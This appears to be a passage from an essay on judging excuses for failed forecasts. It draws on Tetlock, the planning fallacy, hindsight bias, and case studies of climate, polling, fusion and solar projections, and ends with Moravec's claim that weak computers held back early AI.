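Excuses might be fair even when people use them selectively. Tetlock's first precaution was to ask many experts many questions, so that the peculiarities of individual cases would tend to cancel out. Genuine bad luck, for instance, should affect foxes about as often as hedgehogs.

He also changed the scoring to give the excuses some credit. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups, but hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes. He also adjusted for disputes about what had happened, but foxes and hedgehogs raised those about equally often. Finally, he gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount offset the hedgehogs' bold forecasts that failed.

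Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that Tetlock's adjustments for near misses and "right mistakes" failed to close the accuracy gap between the two groups. LeCompte says, a little more exactly, that near-miss credit could close the gap only if it were implausibly large.

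An example shows why so much credit is necessary. A hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance, a fox gives it 40%, and it doesn't happen. We would normally score the outcome as 0, so the hedgehog is off by 0.9 and the fox by 0.4. If we score it as 0.3 because the event nearly happened, the hedgehog is off by 0.6 and the fox by only 0.1. Their errors are equal only if we score the outcome as 0.65, which treats an event that didn't happen as mostly having happened.

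Other defences become less convincing when many people use them. Some hedgehogs said the study was too short and long-term trends would prove them right. But Collins points out that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. Each could reasonably ask for more time, but anyone who believed them all would mostly be wrong.

Blaming an outside shock has a similar problem. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Averaging improves accuracy that much only when errors point in different directions. If one big surprise had caused most of the misses, it should have pushed the errors the same way, and averaging would not have cancelled them out.

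Hedgehogs have one good defence that the study didn't test. The economist John Cochrane suggested that their strength lies in conditional forecasts, because they understand how one thing causes another even if they can't say which causes will operate. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner accepted in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the book's forecasting exercises had failed to capture this. An AI forecaster who says she was right about what fast computers would do, and wrong only about when they would arrive, is making Cochrane's defence. Someone could test it only if she had written down her conditions before the outcome was known.

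Collins also thinks the experts deserve some sympathy, because they were filling in a survey with little at stake and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. That may explain some of their poor accuracy, but not why hedgehogs learned so much more from their successes than from their failures.

### The planning fallacy

People who miss deadlines often argue, like the forecaster, that what went wrong before won't happen again. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe academics who take home a full briefcase every Friday, though they have never got past the first job or two. One of them might blame a visit from his in-laws, and expect to finish everything this weekend because they are away.

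Even if the academic's excuse is true and the in-laws are now away, he should be only slightly more optimistic than before. Suppose ten unrelated things could each spoil a weekend's work, and each has a 10% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With the in-laws away, nine remain, and the chance is still 61%.

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler and colleagues surveyed a class of students, who said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected. In the first experiment, 37 psychology students near the end of their theses predicted when they would hand them in. Those who finished before the study closed had given a best estimate of 34 days on average but took 56. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate,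 and fewer than half met the date they had predicted for if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77). A supervisor could therefore have used the estimates well by adding about two-thirds to each, without knowing why any student was late.

In a second experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students were only trying to look good. They told some students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions, but this made no difference. For academic projects, students predicted 5.8 days on average and took 10.7, although they had been 74% sure of finishing on time. Public scorekeeping may still help other people judge a forecaster, but this evidence suggests that knowing someone will check doesn't necessarily make a forecaster more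 realistic.

In the third experiment, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans and how the work would go. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. Afterwards, each student explained one of their own missed deadlines and one of a friend's. Four research assistants rated the causes students gave for their own missed deadlines as more external, more temporary and more specific to the project than the causes they gave for their friends'.

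The students may still have been right about themselves, since a student who knows that her own printer broke may have no idea what delayed her friend. Outsiders also make mistakes. In a fifth experiment, observers who predicted when other people would finish were too pessimistic. A critic of AI forecasts may likewise blame the forecasters' failings too much and their actual circumstances too little.

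The third experiment also can't show that excuses caused the optimism, because the students gave their explanations after making their predictions. Most had hardly thought about the past while predicting. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing whether people can learn from an old miss. Some students had to recall when they usually finished such assignments, then describe how they might finish this one at the usual time too. Their predictions showed no optimistic bias. Students who only recalled their past finishing times were still too optimistic.

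A person can know her forecasting record, and even explain it accurately, without using it in a new forecast. Someone forecasting AI could use the method that worked by describing how her own date might slip for the same kinds of reasons that earlier dates did. In later experiments, similar instructions usually reduced people's optimism, but not always.

### How explaining changes memory and confidence

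To explain a failed forecast, people have to recall what it was and judge what anyone could have known at the time, and both become harder once they know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings, and told some of them that a particular ending had occurred. Everyone then judged how likely each ending had been.

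Fischhoff had people read an account of an event and told some of them how it ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when it wasn't the real one. Being told also changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered. When he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known the ending, they still overestimated how well they would have predicted it. This error is called hindsight bias.

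Tetlock's experts also showed hindsight bias. They remembered giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they really had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Collins reports Tetlock's remark that experts who remember their forecasts as correct are hard to convince that they made a mistake. Hindsight can also make an explanation look better than it is. People who read a 1950s AI paper today know how weak computers were then compared with later ones, and may easily conclude that its authors should have seen the problem.

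Explaining or imagining a possible outcome also usually makes people think it is more likely, according to the psychologist Derek Koehler's review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler proposes that to explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and look at the evidence on that basis, and that they then have trouble seeing the evidence any other way.

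On this account, a forecaster who spends a week working out how weak computers held back AI will probably end up more confident than her evidence justifies, and so will a sceptic who spends a week explaining why progress must soon stall. People become less confident in an outcome when they also explain how the opposite could happen, so the forecaster could try explaining the same failure by the breakthroughs McCarthy said were missing.

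Tetlock found a similar effect among his experts. He asked some of them how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities of the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average. Dividing by 1.58 to correct the total would lower a 30% scenario to 19%.

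Foxes did worse at this than hedgehogs. Their figures added up to 2.09 on average, and even after they adjusted them to add up to 1, the exercise lowered their accuracy to about the hedgehogs' level. Being open-minded usually helped them, but here it made them take too many stories seriously. LeCompte reports that imagined alternatives to past events had the same effect. "If computers had been faster, the early forecasts would have come true" is one such alternative, and it will probably seem likelier the more detail a forecaster gives it.

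### The flood that never came

The most famous study of failed prophecy no longer supports the claim people usually cite it for. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small American group led by Dorothy Martin. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, she announced that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her followers then became more eager to win converts. The psychologists took this as support for Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

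In 2025 Thomas Kelly published *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly opened archives. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards it soon gave up its beliefs and dissolved. He also found that the researchers had interfered by fabricating psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

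If Kelly is right, the case gives no reason to expect forecasters to become more committed after a failure, and that expectation has to rest on other evidence, such as Tetlock's finding that some hedgehogs grew more confident after being wrong. Martin's explanation is still a clear example of an untestable one, because she gave no way to tell a world her followers had saved from one that was never in danger.

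### Persuading other people

A forecaster's explanation also has to satisfy her audience. Companies face this problem when they report bad results, and they often blame something temporary and outside their control, such as a strike or the weather. Jan Barton and Molly Mercer tested whether this works in *To Blame or Not to Blame* (2005), an experiment in which professional financial analysts judged a company that had performed poorly. Some analysts read a plausible external explanation, some read an implausible one, and others read none.

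Compared with no explanation, the plausible explanation led analysts to forecast higher earnings. The implausible one led them to forecast lower earnings, partly because it damaged their opinion of the managers.

These professional analysts weighed the reasons, unlike the members of the public in McMahon and Rholes's central bank experiment, who responded the same way whether the bank blamed shocks or its own mistakes. But the analysts could judge only whether the explanation fitted what they already knew about the company and its industry. A false explanation can fit that knowledge. People whose forecasts failed for strange reasons are the most likely to lose trust unfairly, because their explanations may sound absurd even when true.

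The experiment also suggests why an accepted explanation is poor evidence that the forecaster is right. Managers know their audience and can choose the most believable of several causes. An AI forecaster who blames past failures on weak computers has the same advantage, because people already know that early computers were weak.

### When holding on is reasonable

Keeping a theory after a failed prediction can be rational. Gershman argues that good reasoning can look just like stubbornness from outside. On his account, someone with strong evidence for a central claim and weaker evidence for an assumption should mostly blame the assumption when a prediction fails, as Strevens's formula implies. That person would reason the same way about a theory they disliked.

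His argument works only if three conditions hold. Before the failure, she must have been much more confident in the central claim than in the assumption. There must be only a few plausible alternatives to that assumption. And each alternative must make what happened nearly certain, because one that would only sometimes lead to such a failure explains it less well.

The last condition can make a large difference. Strevens's formula assumes it, so an enthusiast who was 90% sure of a method and 60% sure of getting enough compute could still be 78% sure of the method after a failure. But suppose that programs became superb at chess but stayed hopeless at ordinary conversation. If a sound method that was short of compute would produce this result only one time in five, and an unsound method would certainly produce it, her confidence should fall to 42%.

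Gershman applies his argument to optimism. In an experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao, people guessed how they ranked for intelligence and physical attractiveness, then learned whether they had ranked above or below another participant chosen at random. They responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but discounted bad news. Gershman points out that someone who already has good reason to think she is attractive might reasonably suspect that a low rating came from a harsh judge, so discounting it need not be vanity.

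He also describes an experiment that varied how good an excuse people had for a bad result. Participants chose between two mines, hoping to find gold rather than rocks. Some knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, so rocks were reliable evidence about the mine and gold wasn't. Others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks, which made gold the reliable evidence. People learned more from bad results when there was a tycoon than when there was a bandit. But they still leaned towards optimism across the whole experiment, so the evidence only partly justified their excuses.

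A fair forecaster would look for outside events that helped her forecasts as well as those that hurt them. If she discounts a failure because governments cut funding, she should also discount a success that came during an unexpected investment boom. Likewise, a sceptic who blames the boom for his wrong forecast of a slowdown should also ask whether a funding cut helped an earlier forecast of a slowdown come true.

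People may also find failures easier to dismiss when they are clustered. Gershman cites research by Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker, who showed people facts that contradicted a stereotype. People changed the stereotype less when a few members of the group accounted for all the contradictions than when the contradictions were spread over many members, because they could treat the few as exceptions. Similarly, a forecaster can dismiss five missed dates more easily if they all fell during one recession, which can be called an exception, than if they fell in different decades.

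Gershman calls it an unresolved question whether people are actually rational in this way. He thinks experimenters can test this by measuring what people believe beforehand and checking whether they revise those beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In studies of this kind, people have used both their earlier beliefs and the new evidence, but haven't followed the rule exactly.

Tetlock's study of how experts changed their minds was close to such a test, since he calculated the required change from the experts' own probabilities. When events went against the hedgehogs, they made only 19% of that change. Suspecting a fluke doesn't justify the shortfall, because they should have allowed for flukes in their original probabilities. Their forecasts would then have been less confident, and Bayes' rule would have required a smaller change after the miss.

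## In other fields, did forecasters who explained their errors do better afterwards?

People often excuse their own failed forecasts too readily, but a convenient excuse can still be true. One way to judge such explanations is to look at fields where forecasters were wrong, gave a reason and then forecast again. Climate scientists, American pollsters, fusion researchers and solar power analysts have all done this, with very different results.

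### Climate models

To project how warm the world will get, a climate scientist needs a model of how temperature responds to a disturbance in the balance between the energy the earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. The scientist also needs an estimate of how large that disturbance will be, which depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide and other gases people emit. Scientists call the disturbance "forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre. The physics in the model is like a forecaster's central claim, and the estimate of future forcing is like an auxiliary assumption.

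The best-known miss came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who published three scenarios for future warming in 1988. He thought the middle one, Scenario B, was perhaps the most plausible, but it overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. His defenders said that the physics was sound and that he had assumed too much forcing, particularly from methane and halocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

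Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested this explanation on 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including Hansen's three. Their method does the same job as a rerun with actual inputs, but they didn't run the old models again. They compared the warming that each model projected per unit of forcing with the warming per unit of forcing that really occurred:

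1. Take the projected temperatures and forcings from the year of publication up to 2017, or up to the end of the projection if that came first.
2. Calculate how much the temperature rises for each extra watt per square metre.
3. Multiply by 3.7, the forcing that results from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. This gives the warming that the model implies for a doubling.
4. Do the same for the real world, using five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing to allow for uncertainty in both.
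5. Count the projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two results includes zero.

The method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing. That holds when forcing rises steadily, but not in Hansen's Scenario C, where forcing stops rising after 2000.

Judged on temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. After the correction for forcing, 14 were, including Hansen's Scenario B. Scenario B projected 54% too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Correcting for that leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54/1.27), which is within the margin of error. The difference in forcing therefore explains more than half of Hansen's error, and the rest is too small to be evidence against his physics.

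The correction also made one projection look worse. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection had matched the observed temperatures, but it failed once Hausfather and colleagues took forcing into account. Several models of that period got the temperature right partly because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the delay while the oceans absorb heat, which gave too much warming per unit of forcing, and they left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little forcing. Checking only the failed projections would not have revealed this.

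The improvement from 10 to 14 is also smaller than it sounds. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The actual forcing is uncertain, which widens the margin of error for many projections and makes it easier for them to pass. The correction helped projections with badly wrong inputs, such as Hansen's, but did not make the group as a whole more accurate.

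Later projections did somewhat better. Temperature projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, scored 0.63 for its 1990 report, 0.73 for 1995 and 0.81 for 2001. But the later projections cover shorter periods, and the 2001 score could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 0.98.

The blog RealClimate (2019) argues that these results should make people more confident that current climate models are right for mostly the right reasons. That is fair for the physics, but the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) points out that the emission forecasts come from social and economic projections made outside the climate model. Most of the old projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, and getting the physics right doesn't correct that. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how warm it will get,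 so she needs a good emissions forecast too.

Hausfather and colleagues could run their test only because the old papers included their carbon dioxide assumptions alongside their temperature projections. They left out papers that didn't.

### Election polls

The national polls in 2016 were good. On average they had Hillary Clinton ahead by about 3 percentage points, and she won the popular vote by 2. But presidential elections are decided state by state, and polls wrongly put her ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Forecasters had given her anything from a 71% to a 99% chance of becoming president.

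The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, had already set up a committee to review the year's polls. In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues found good evidence for two causes. One was that many voters decided late. In Wisconsin, about 13% decided in the final week, and they favoured Donald Trump by nearly 30 points. If those voters had been evenly split before, their late decisions alone would have moved the margin by about 4 points.

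The other cause was that the polls included too many university graduates, who are more willing to answer surveys. Pollsters can correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but many didn't weight by education because it had never seemed to matter. In 2012 the most and least educated voters had both favoured Barack Obama, so the extra people with postgraduate degrees made up for the missing people with little education. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so the extra graduates no longer made up for the missing voters.

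Two university pollsters tested this explanation by reweighting their own polls by education. The University of New Hampshire's last poll had Clinton ahead by 11 points in the state. After reweighting, it showed a tie, and she won by 0.4 points. The pollster, Andrew Smith, told PolitiFact that "everything snapped back to being accurate". Michigan State University's poll had her ahead by 17 points in Michigan, where she lost by 0.2. Reweighting cut her lead to 10 points, removing only about two-fifths of the error. Most of its interviews took place before mid-October, so the poll also missed the late movement to Trump.

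The 10 points left over in Michigan and the online polls were both warning signs that education was not the whole explanation. Kennedy and colleagues compared five online pollsters that polled the same seven contests, and found that the three that weighted by education did about as well as the two that didn't.

Pollsters still adopted the remedy, which was to weight by education. In the last two weeks of the 2016 campaign, only 18% of pollsters in Michigan and 27% in Wisconsin appear to have done this. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues) found that by 2020, 92% of the state presidential polls that disclosed their weighting weighted by education. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to recalculate the errors for all three elections. The table shows the average error in the gap between the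 two main candidates, in percentage points, and how far the polls leaned towards the Democrat.

| Election | National polls: average miss | National polls: lean to Democrat | State polls: average miss | State polls: lean to Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

After pollsters fixed the education problem, the national polls got much worse in 2020. State polls missed by slightly less on average but leaned further towards the Democrat. Clinton and colleagues, who used a slightly different set of polls, called that year's national error the largest in 40 years.

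They could rule out several causes. Nearly all polls now weighted by education. Few voters were undecided, and those who decided in the last week were as likely to choose Biden as Trump. Trump's supporters didn't seem to be hiding their views either, because the polls leaned even further towards Democrats in races for senator and governor, where Trump wasn't a candidate.

Clinton and colleagues were confident that part of the error came from differences between people who answer polls and people who don't, but they could not determine which voters the polls had missed. Suppose 45% of voters are Republicans, and every Republican backs either Trump or Biden. If 95% of all Republicans back Trump but only 91% of those who answer polls do, a pollster who interviewed the right number of Republicans would still overstate Biden's lead by 3.6 points, about as much as the national polls did. But the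 polls could also have included too few Republicans, or unrepresentative new voters. Clinton and colleagues concluded that they couldn't choose between these explanations without knowing how people who refused to answer polls had voted, which they couldn't learn from the data they had.

Pollsters forecast the 2024 election without a diagnosis of their earlier errors, and they did better. State polls were the most accurate in a presidential election since 1944. Many pollsters now also adjusted for how people had voted in 2020. Pasek and colleagues tested the effect of this adjustment by reweighting raw data that pollsters shared. Before weighting, the samples leaned towards the Democrats by an average of 8.6 points. Weighting by demographics such as age and education reduced this to 5.5, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4.

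Adjusting for past votes therefore helped, though Clinton and colleagues had found that a similar adjustment, using 2016 votes, didn't fully correct the 2020 polls. Pasek and colleagues found that most choices of method had little to do with how accurate a poll was in 2024, and they could not say whether the underlying problem remained. For the third presidential election in a row, the polls leaned towards the Democrat, and Trump was on the ballot each time. There was almost no lean in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. An election without Trump would help to show whether he was the cause.

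An old problem also came back in 2024. Kennedy and colleagues had suspected that some pollsters went wrong in 2016 by assuming that the same kinds of people would vote as in 2012. In 2024 most pollsters assumed an electorate much like 2020's, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden. Weighting by past votes can make this mistake worse, because it ties a poll to the previous electorate.

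The explanation of the 2016 polling error was therefore true and useful, but it did not make the next forecasts accurate. Someone who heard it in 2017 and expected good polls in 2020 would have overlooked other possible causes of error.

### Fusion power

Fusion reactors would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. People often joke that fusion is always 30 years away, and its supporters often reply that governments never paid for it. This excuse, unlike many, is based on something written before the delay.

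The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave five dates for a demonstration reactor, one for each of five funding levels.

| Funding level | Demonstration reactor running by | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
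| III. Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The officials treated Logic III as the reference case and projected its reactor for 1998. They expected Logic III to need about $650 million in 1984, in 1978 dollars. The American programme received about $470 million that year, or about $300 million in 1978 dollars. Budgets later fell further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Congress gave the programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested for 1996, and told the department to focus more on the underlying science.

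The 1998 date was therefore a conditional forecast whose condition was never met, so it is unfair to list it as a failed prediction. The reason for the low funding also helps the planners' case. The Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 dated from the energy crisis of the 1970s, and that the need had since become less urgent. By contrast, governments cut funding for early AI largely because its results had disappointed them.

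But this doesn't show that the money would have produced a reactor by 1998. The planners listed the results of physics and engineering research as separate influences on the date. Their leading design was the tokamak, which uses magnets to hold hot gas in a ring. Even with Logic III funding, they thought a tokamak demonstration reactor might start in 1995 if early results were good, or in 2005 if they were poor. If the results were even worse, they would have to reassess the approach, and they gave no date for that case.

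Others also had technical doubts. The government's auditors told Congress that fusion's commercial future was unknown and warned against relying on it to solve energy problems in the near or medium term (GAO, 1979). The Energy Research Advisory Board (1986) worried that settling too early on the conventional tokamak might delay a commercial reactor if another design proved better. More money would have let researchers try several designs at once, but all of them might still have failed.

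Even the projects that governments did fund ran late. Officials in 1976 expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. An international partnership is building a much larger experimental reactor, ITER, in France at a cost of many billions of dollars. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to start it in about 2016. In 2024 they announced plans to begin research in 2034, partly because they had to repair faulty components. Money was not the only thing holding ITER back, though dividing the work among so many countries may have caused delays that a national programme would have avoided.

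In December 2022, scientists at an American laboratory used lasers to get more energy out of a fusion fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it, though the lasers drew far more energy than that from the grid. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by 2025. If a lack of money was the main obstacle, this investment should speed up progress. But even a quick success wouldn't show what more money would have achieved by 1998, because today's companies have better magnets and computers than anyone had then.

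The officials who made the 1976 plan deserve credit for stating their conditions in advance. But the lack of money, like the builder's tile strike, only removes a reason to doubt their schedule and doesn't show that it was realistic.

### Solar power

Forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake and were too cautious. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The main scenario in the 2009 edition had the world reaching less than 250 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but it had more than that by the end of 2016. Later editions started from a higher level but repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, while actual installations kept growing.

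The IEA's explanation is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one is meant to show what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced. This explanation combines two kinds of excuse: that the IEA never made a forecast, and that the condition for its projection wasn't met. It is partly fair, because governments later increased their support for solar power.

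But the IEA's analysts also had to assume how fast solar panels would get cheaper and how quickly factories could make them, and panels got cheaper much faster than they expected. To separate the effects of policy and cost, someone could rerun the 2009 model with the policies governments actually adopted and its original cost assumptions. If the model still projected far too little solar power, stronger policies couldn't be the whole explanation.

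The direction of the errors also suggests that the scenarios were wrong about more than policy. Governments sometimes weaken their support for solar power, so a scenario with only policy errors should sometimes be too high. When nearly all the scenarios are too low, a reader who wants a forecast should adjust them upwards, even if the IEA doesn't call them forecasts.

The later outlooks were much higher but still too low. The main scenario in the 2023 edition had the world installing about 500 gigawatts of solar panels in 2030, but the world installed more than that in 2024.

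### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Explanation for the miss | Did anyone test it with actual inputs? | Did the method change? | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Too much assumed forcing | Yes, on 17 projections | Models became more detailed, but not because of this test | Somewhat better, over shorter periods |
| Polls in 2016 | Too many graduates in the samples | Yes, on a few polls | Yes, almost everywhere | Worse nationally in 2020, better in 2024 |
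| Polls in 2020 | Differences between people who answer and people who don't | No, the necessary data do not exist | Yes, with more use of past votes | Better in 2024, but with the same lean |
| Fusion | Too little money | No, and nobody can now run the 1976 programme | Designs changed for many reasons | Dates kept slipping |
| Solar | Policies became stronger | It could be tested, at least in part | Later scenarios were higher | Still too low |

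The climate explanation is the best supported, and its supporters had the least freedom to adjust it. The old papers had fixed the physics and the projected forcing, and other researchers had estimated the real forcing. Hausfather and colleagues also applied the same correction to every projection, including the successful ones. Smith's reweighted poll in New Hampshire was a fair test too, but a single poll can be accurate by luck, and the one in Michigan was much less accurate.

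Rerunning a model with corrected inputs tests only those inputs. If the model still gives a wrong answer, something else is also wrong, and the size of the remaining error suggests how much. If it gives the right answer, other errors may be cancelling out, as they did in the climate models of the 1970s. The same is true of rerunning AI forecasting models with newer figures for compute and algorithmic progress.

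Accurate explanations also didn't guarantee better forecasts. Pollsters had a true explanation for their 2016 errors and then did worse nationally, whereas they had no firm explanation for their 2020 errors and then did better. Circumstances can change more between forecasts than any correction can offset, so one later success or failure is weak evidence about whether an explanation was right. Pollsters get a new test every few years, but forecasters of fusion power and human-level AI may wait decades for one.

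### How much can four cases show?

There is little systematic research beyond these cases. Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check them. They were also vague. For example, a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 included no description of what such a machine would have to do.

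Even precise forecasts can be hard to score fairly. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts and later decided that nobody should draw major conclusions from it. The researchers had treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

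Muehlhauser's most important complaint here is that very few studies can show what made some forecasts more accurate than others. To test whether explaining past errors helps, researchers would need to randomly assign some forecasters to study their errors and others to carry on as before, then compare their later forecasts. For long-range forecasts, the results would take at least ten years. Tetlock's study of political experts came close to meeting Muehlhauser's other standards, but most of its "long-term" results were for forecasts of only three to five years.

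The four cases here cannot fill that gap. They are famous and well documented, so they probably make explanations look easier to check than they usually are. They are also too few to show how often explanations lead to better forecasts. Even if the four had been picked at random and the explanation had led to better forecasts in two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

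## Was too little computing power the real reason?

People usually blame the failure of early AI forecasts on weak computers. Nobody can rerun 1957 with modern machines to see whether Herbert Simon's predictions would have come true, but researchers can look for cases where hardware and methods improved separately. Some fields had much faster computers than the rest of AI, and some experimenters have run old programs on new machines or new programs on old ones.

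### Thirty years at the same speed

Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) gives the most detailed version of this explanation. From about 1960 to 1990, he argued, a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. Computing got much cheaper in that time, but the money available for each machine fell about as fast. AI researchers worked on $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Then prices levelled off and speeds rose, passing 100 MIPS by 1997.

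Chess was the main exception. Its prestige attracted large computer companies, which gave chess programmers some of the fastest machines in the world. While much of AI disappointed people, chess programs improved steadily from beginners in 1956 to world champion in 1997. Over that period, the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale for rating chess players, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the programs' strength. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, that share ranged from 49% to 94%. Moravec had guessed that oil exploration was another field rich enough to escape the shortage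 of computing power.

These are only correlations. Chess programmers also found better methods over those 62 years. The share attributed to computing power includes the effect of any improvement in methods that kept pace with it, so the remaining 12% doesn't measure how much methods mattered.

Moravec's 30-year standstill is also less certain than it sounds. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the compute used to train 19 milestone systems from 1952 to 2010 and found that it doubled about every 21 months. Both findings could be true, because researchers can increase training compute by running the same machine for longer. A 1 MIPS computer carries out 60 million instructions in a minute and about 600 billion in a week. Some of the growth also came after 1990. But the standstill was only approximate, since Moravec wrote in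 *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s.

### Hanson's two questions

The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's history in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He first asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the fastest computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to show that those machines had also stayed at 1 MIPS.

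Moravec replied that AI projects could hardly ever afford a supercomputer. A few laboratories had a Connection Machine, which contained thousands of small processors. But in 1992 he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one, only twice the speed of his desktop computer. He added that McCarthy and others hadn't thought they needed more power. The second reason is a weaker excuse, because it means they misjudged the task.

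When Hanson pressed him about sacking researchers, Moravec gave an example that assumed human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a $100,000 workstation provides 100 MIPS, and the power available for a given price doubles every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would wait 20 years, because 20 doublings multiply their power about a million times. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough power after 14 years, but Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. He therefore accepted that AI needs a lot of trial and error as well as fast computers, and claimed only that computing power was the scarcer of the two in 1998.

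Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Progress had followed hardware in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought slow computers were the main obstacle there. They had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer would not necessarily supply. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the collection of that knowledge, and Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases.

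Later events support Moravec's view better than his answer did. Language models have picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge by training on text, which takes a huge amount of compute. But the training also required far more digital text than researchers had in 1980.

### How much computing does a brain do?

To work out how large the shortage was, Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job:

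1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in each image.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which would take a computer 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

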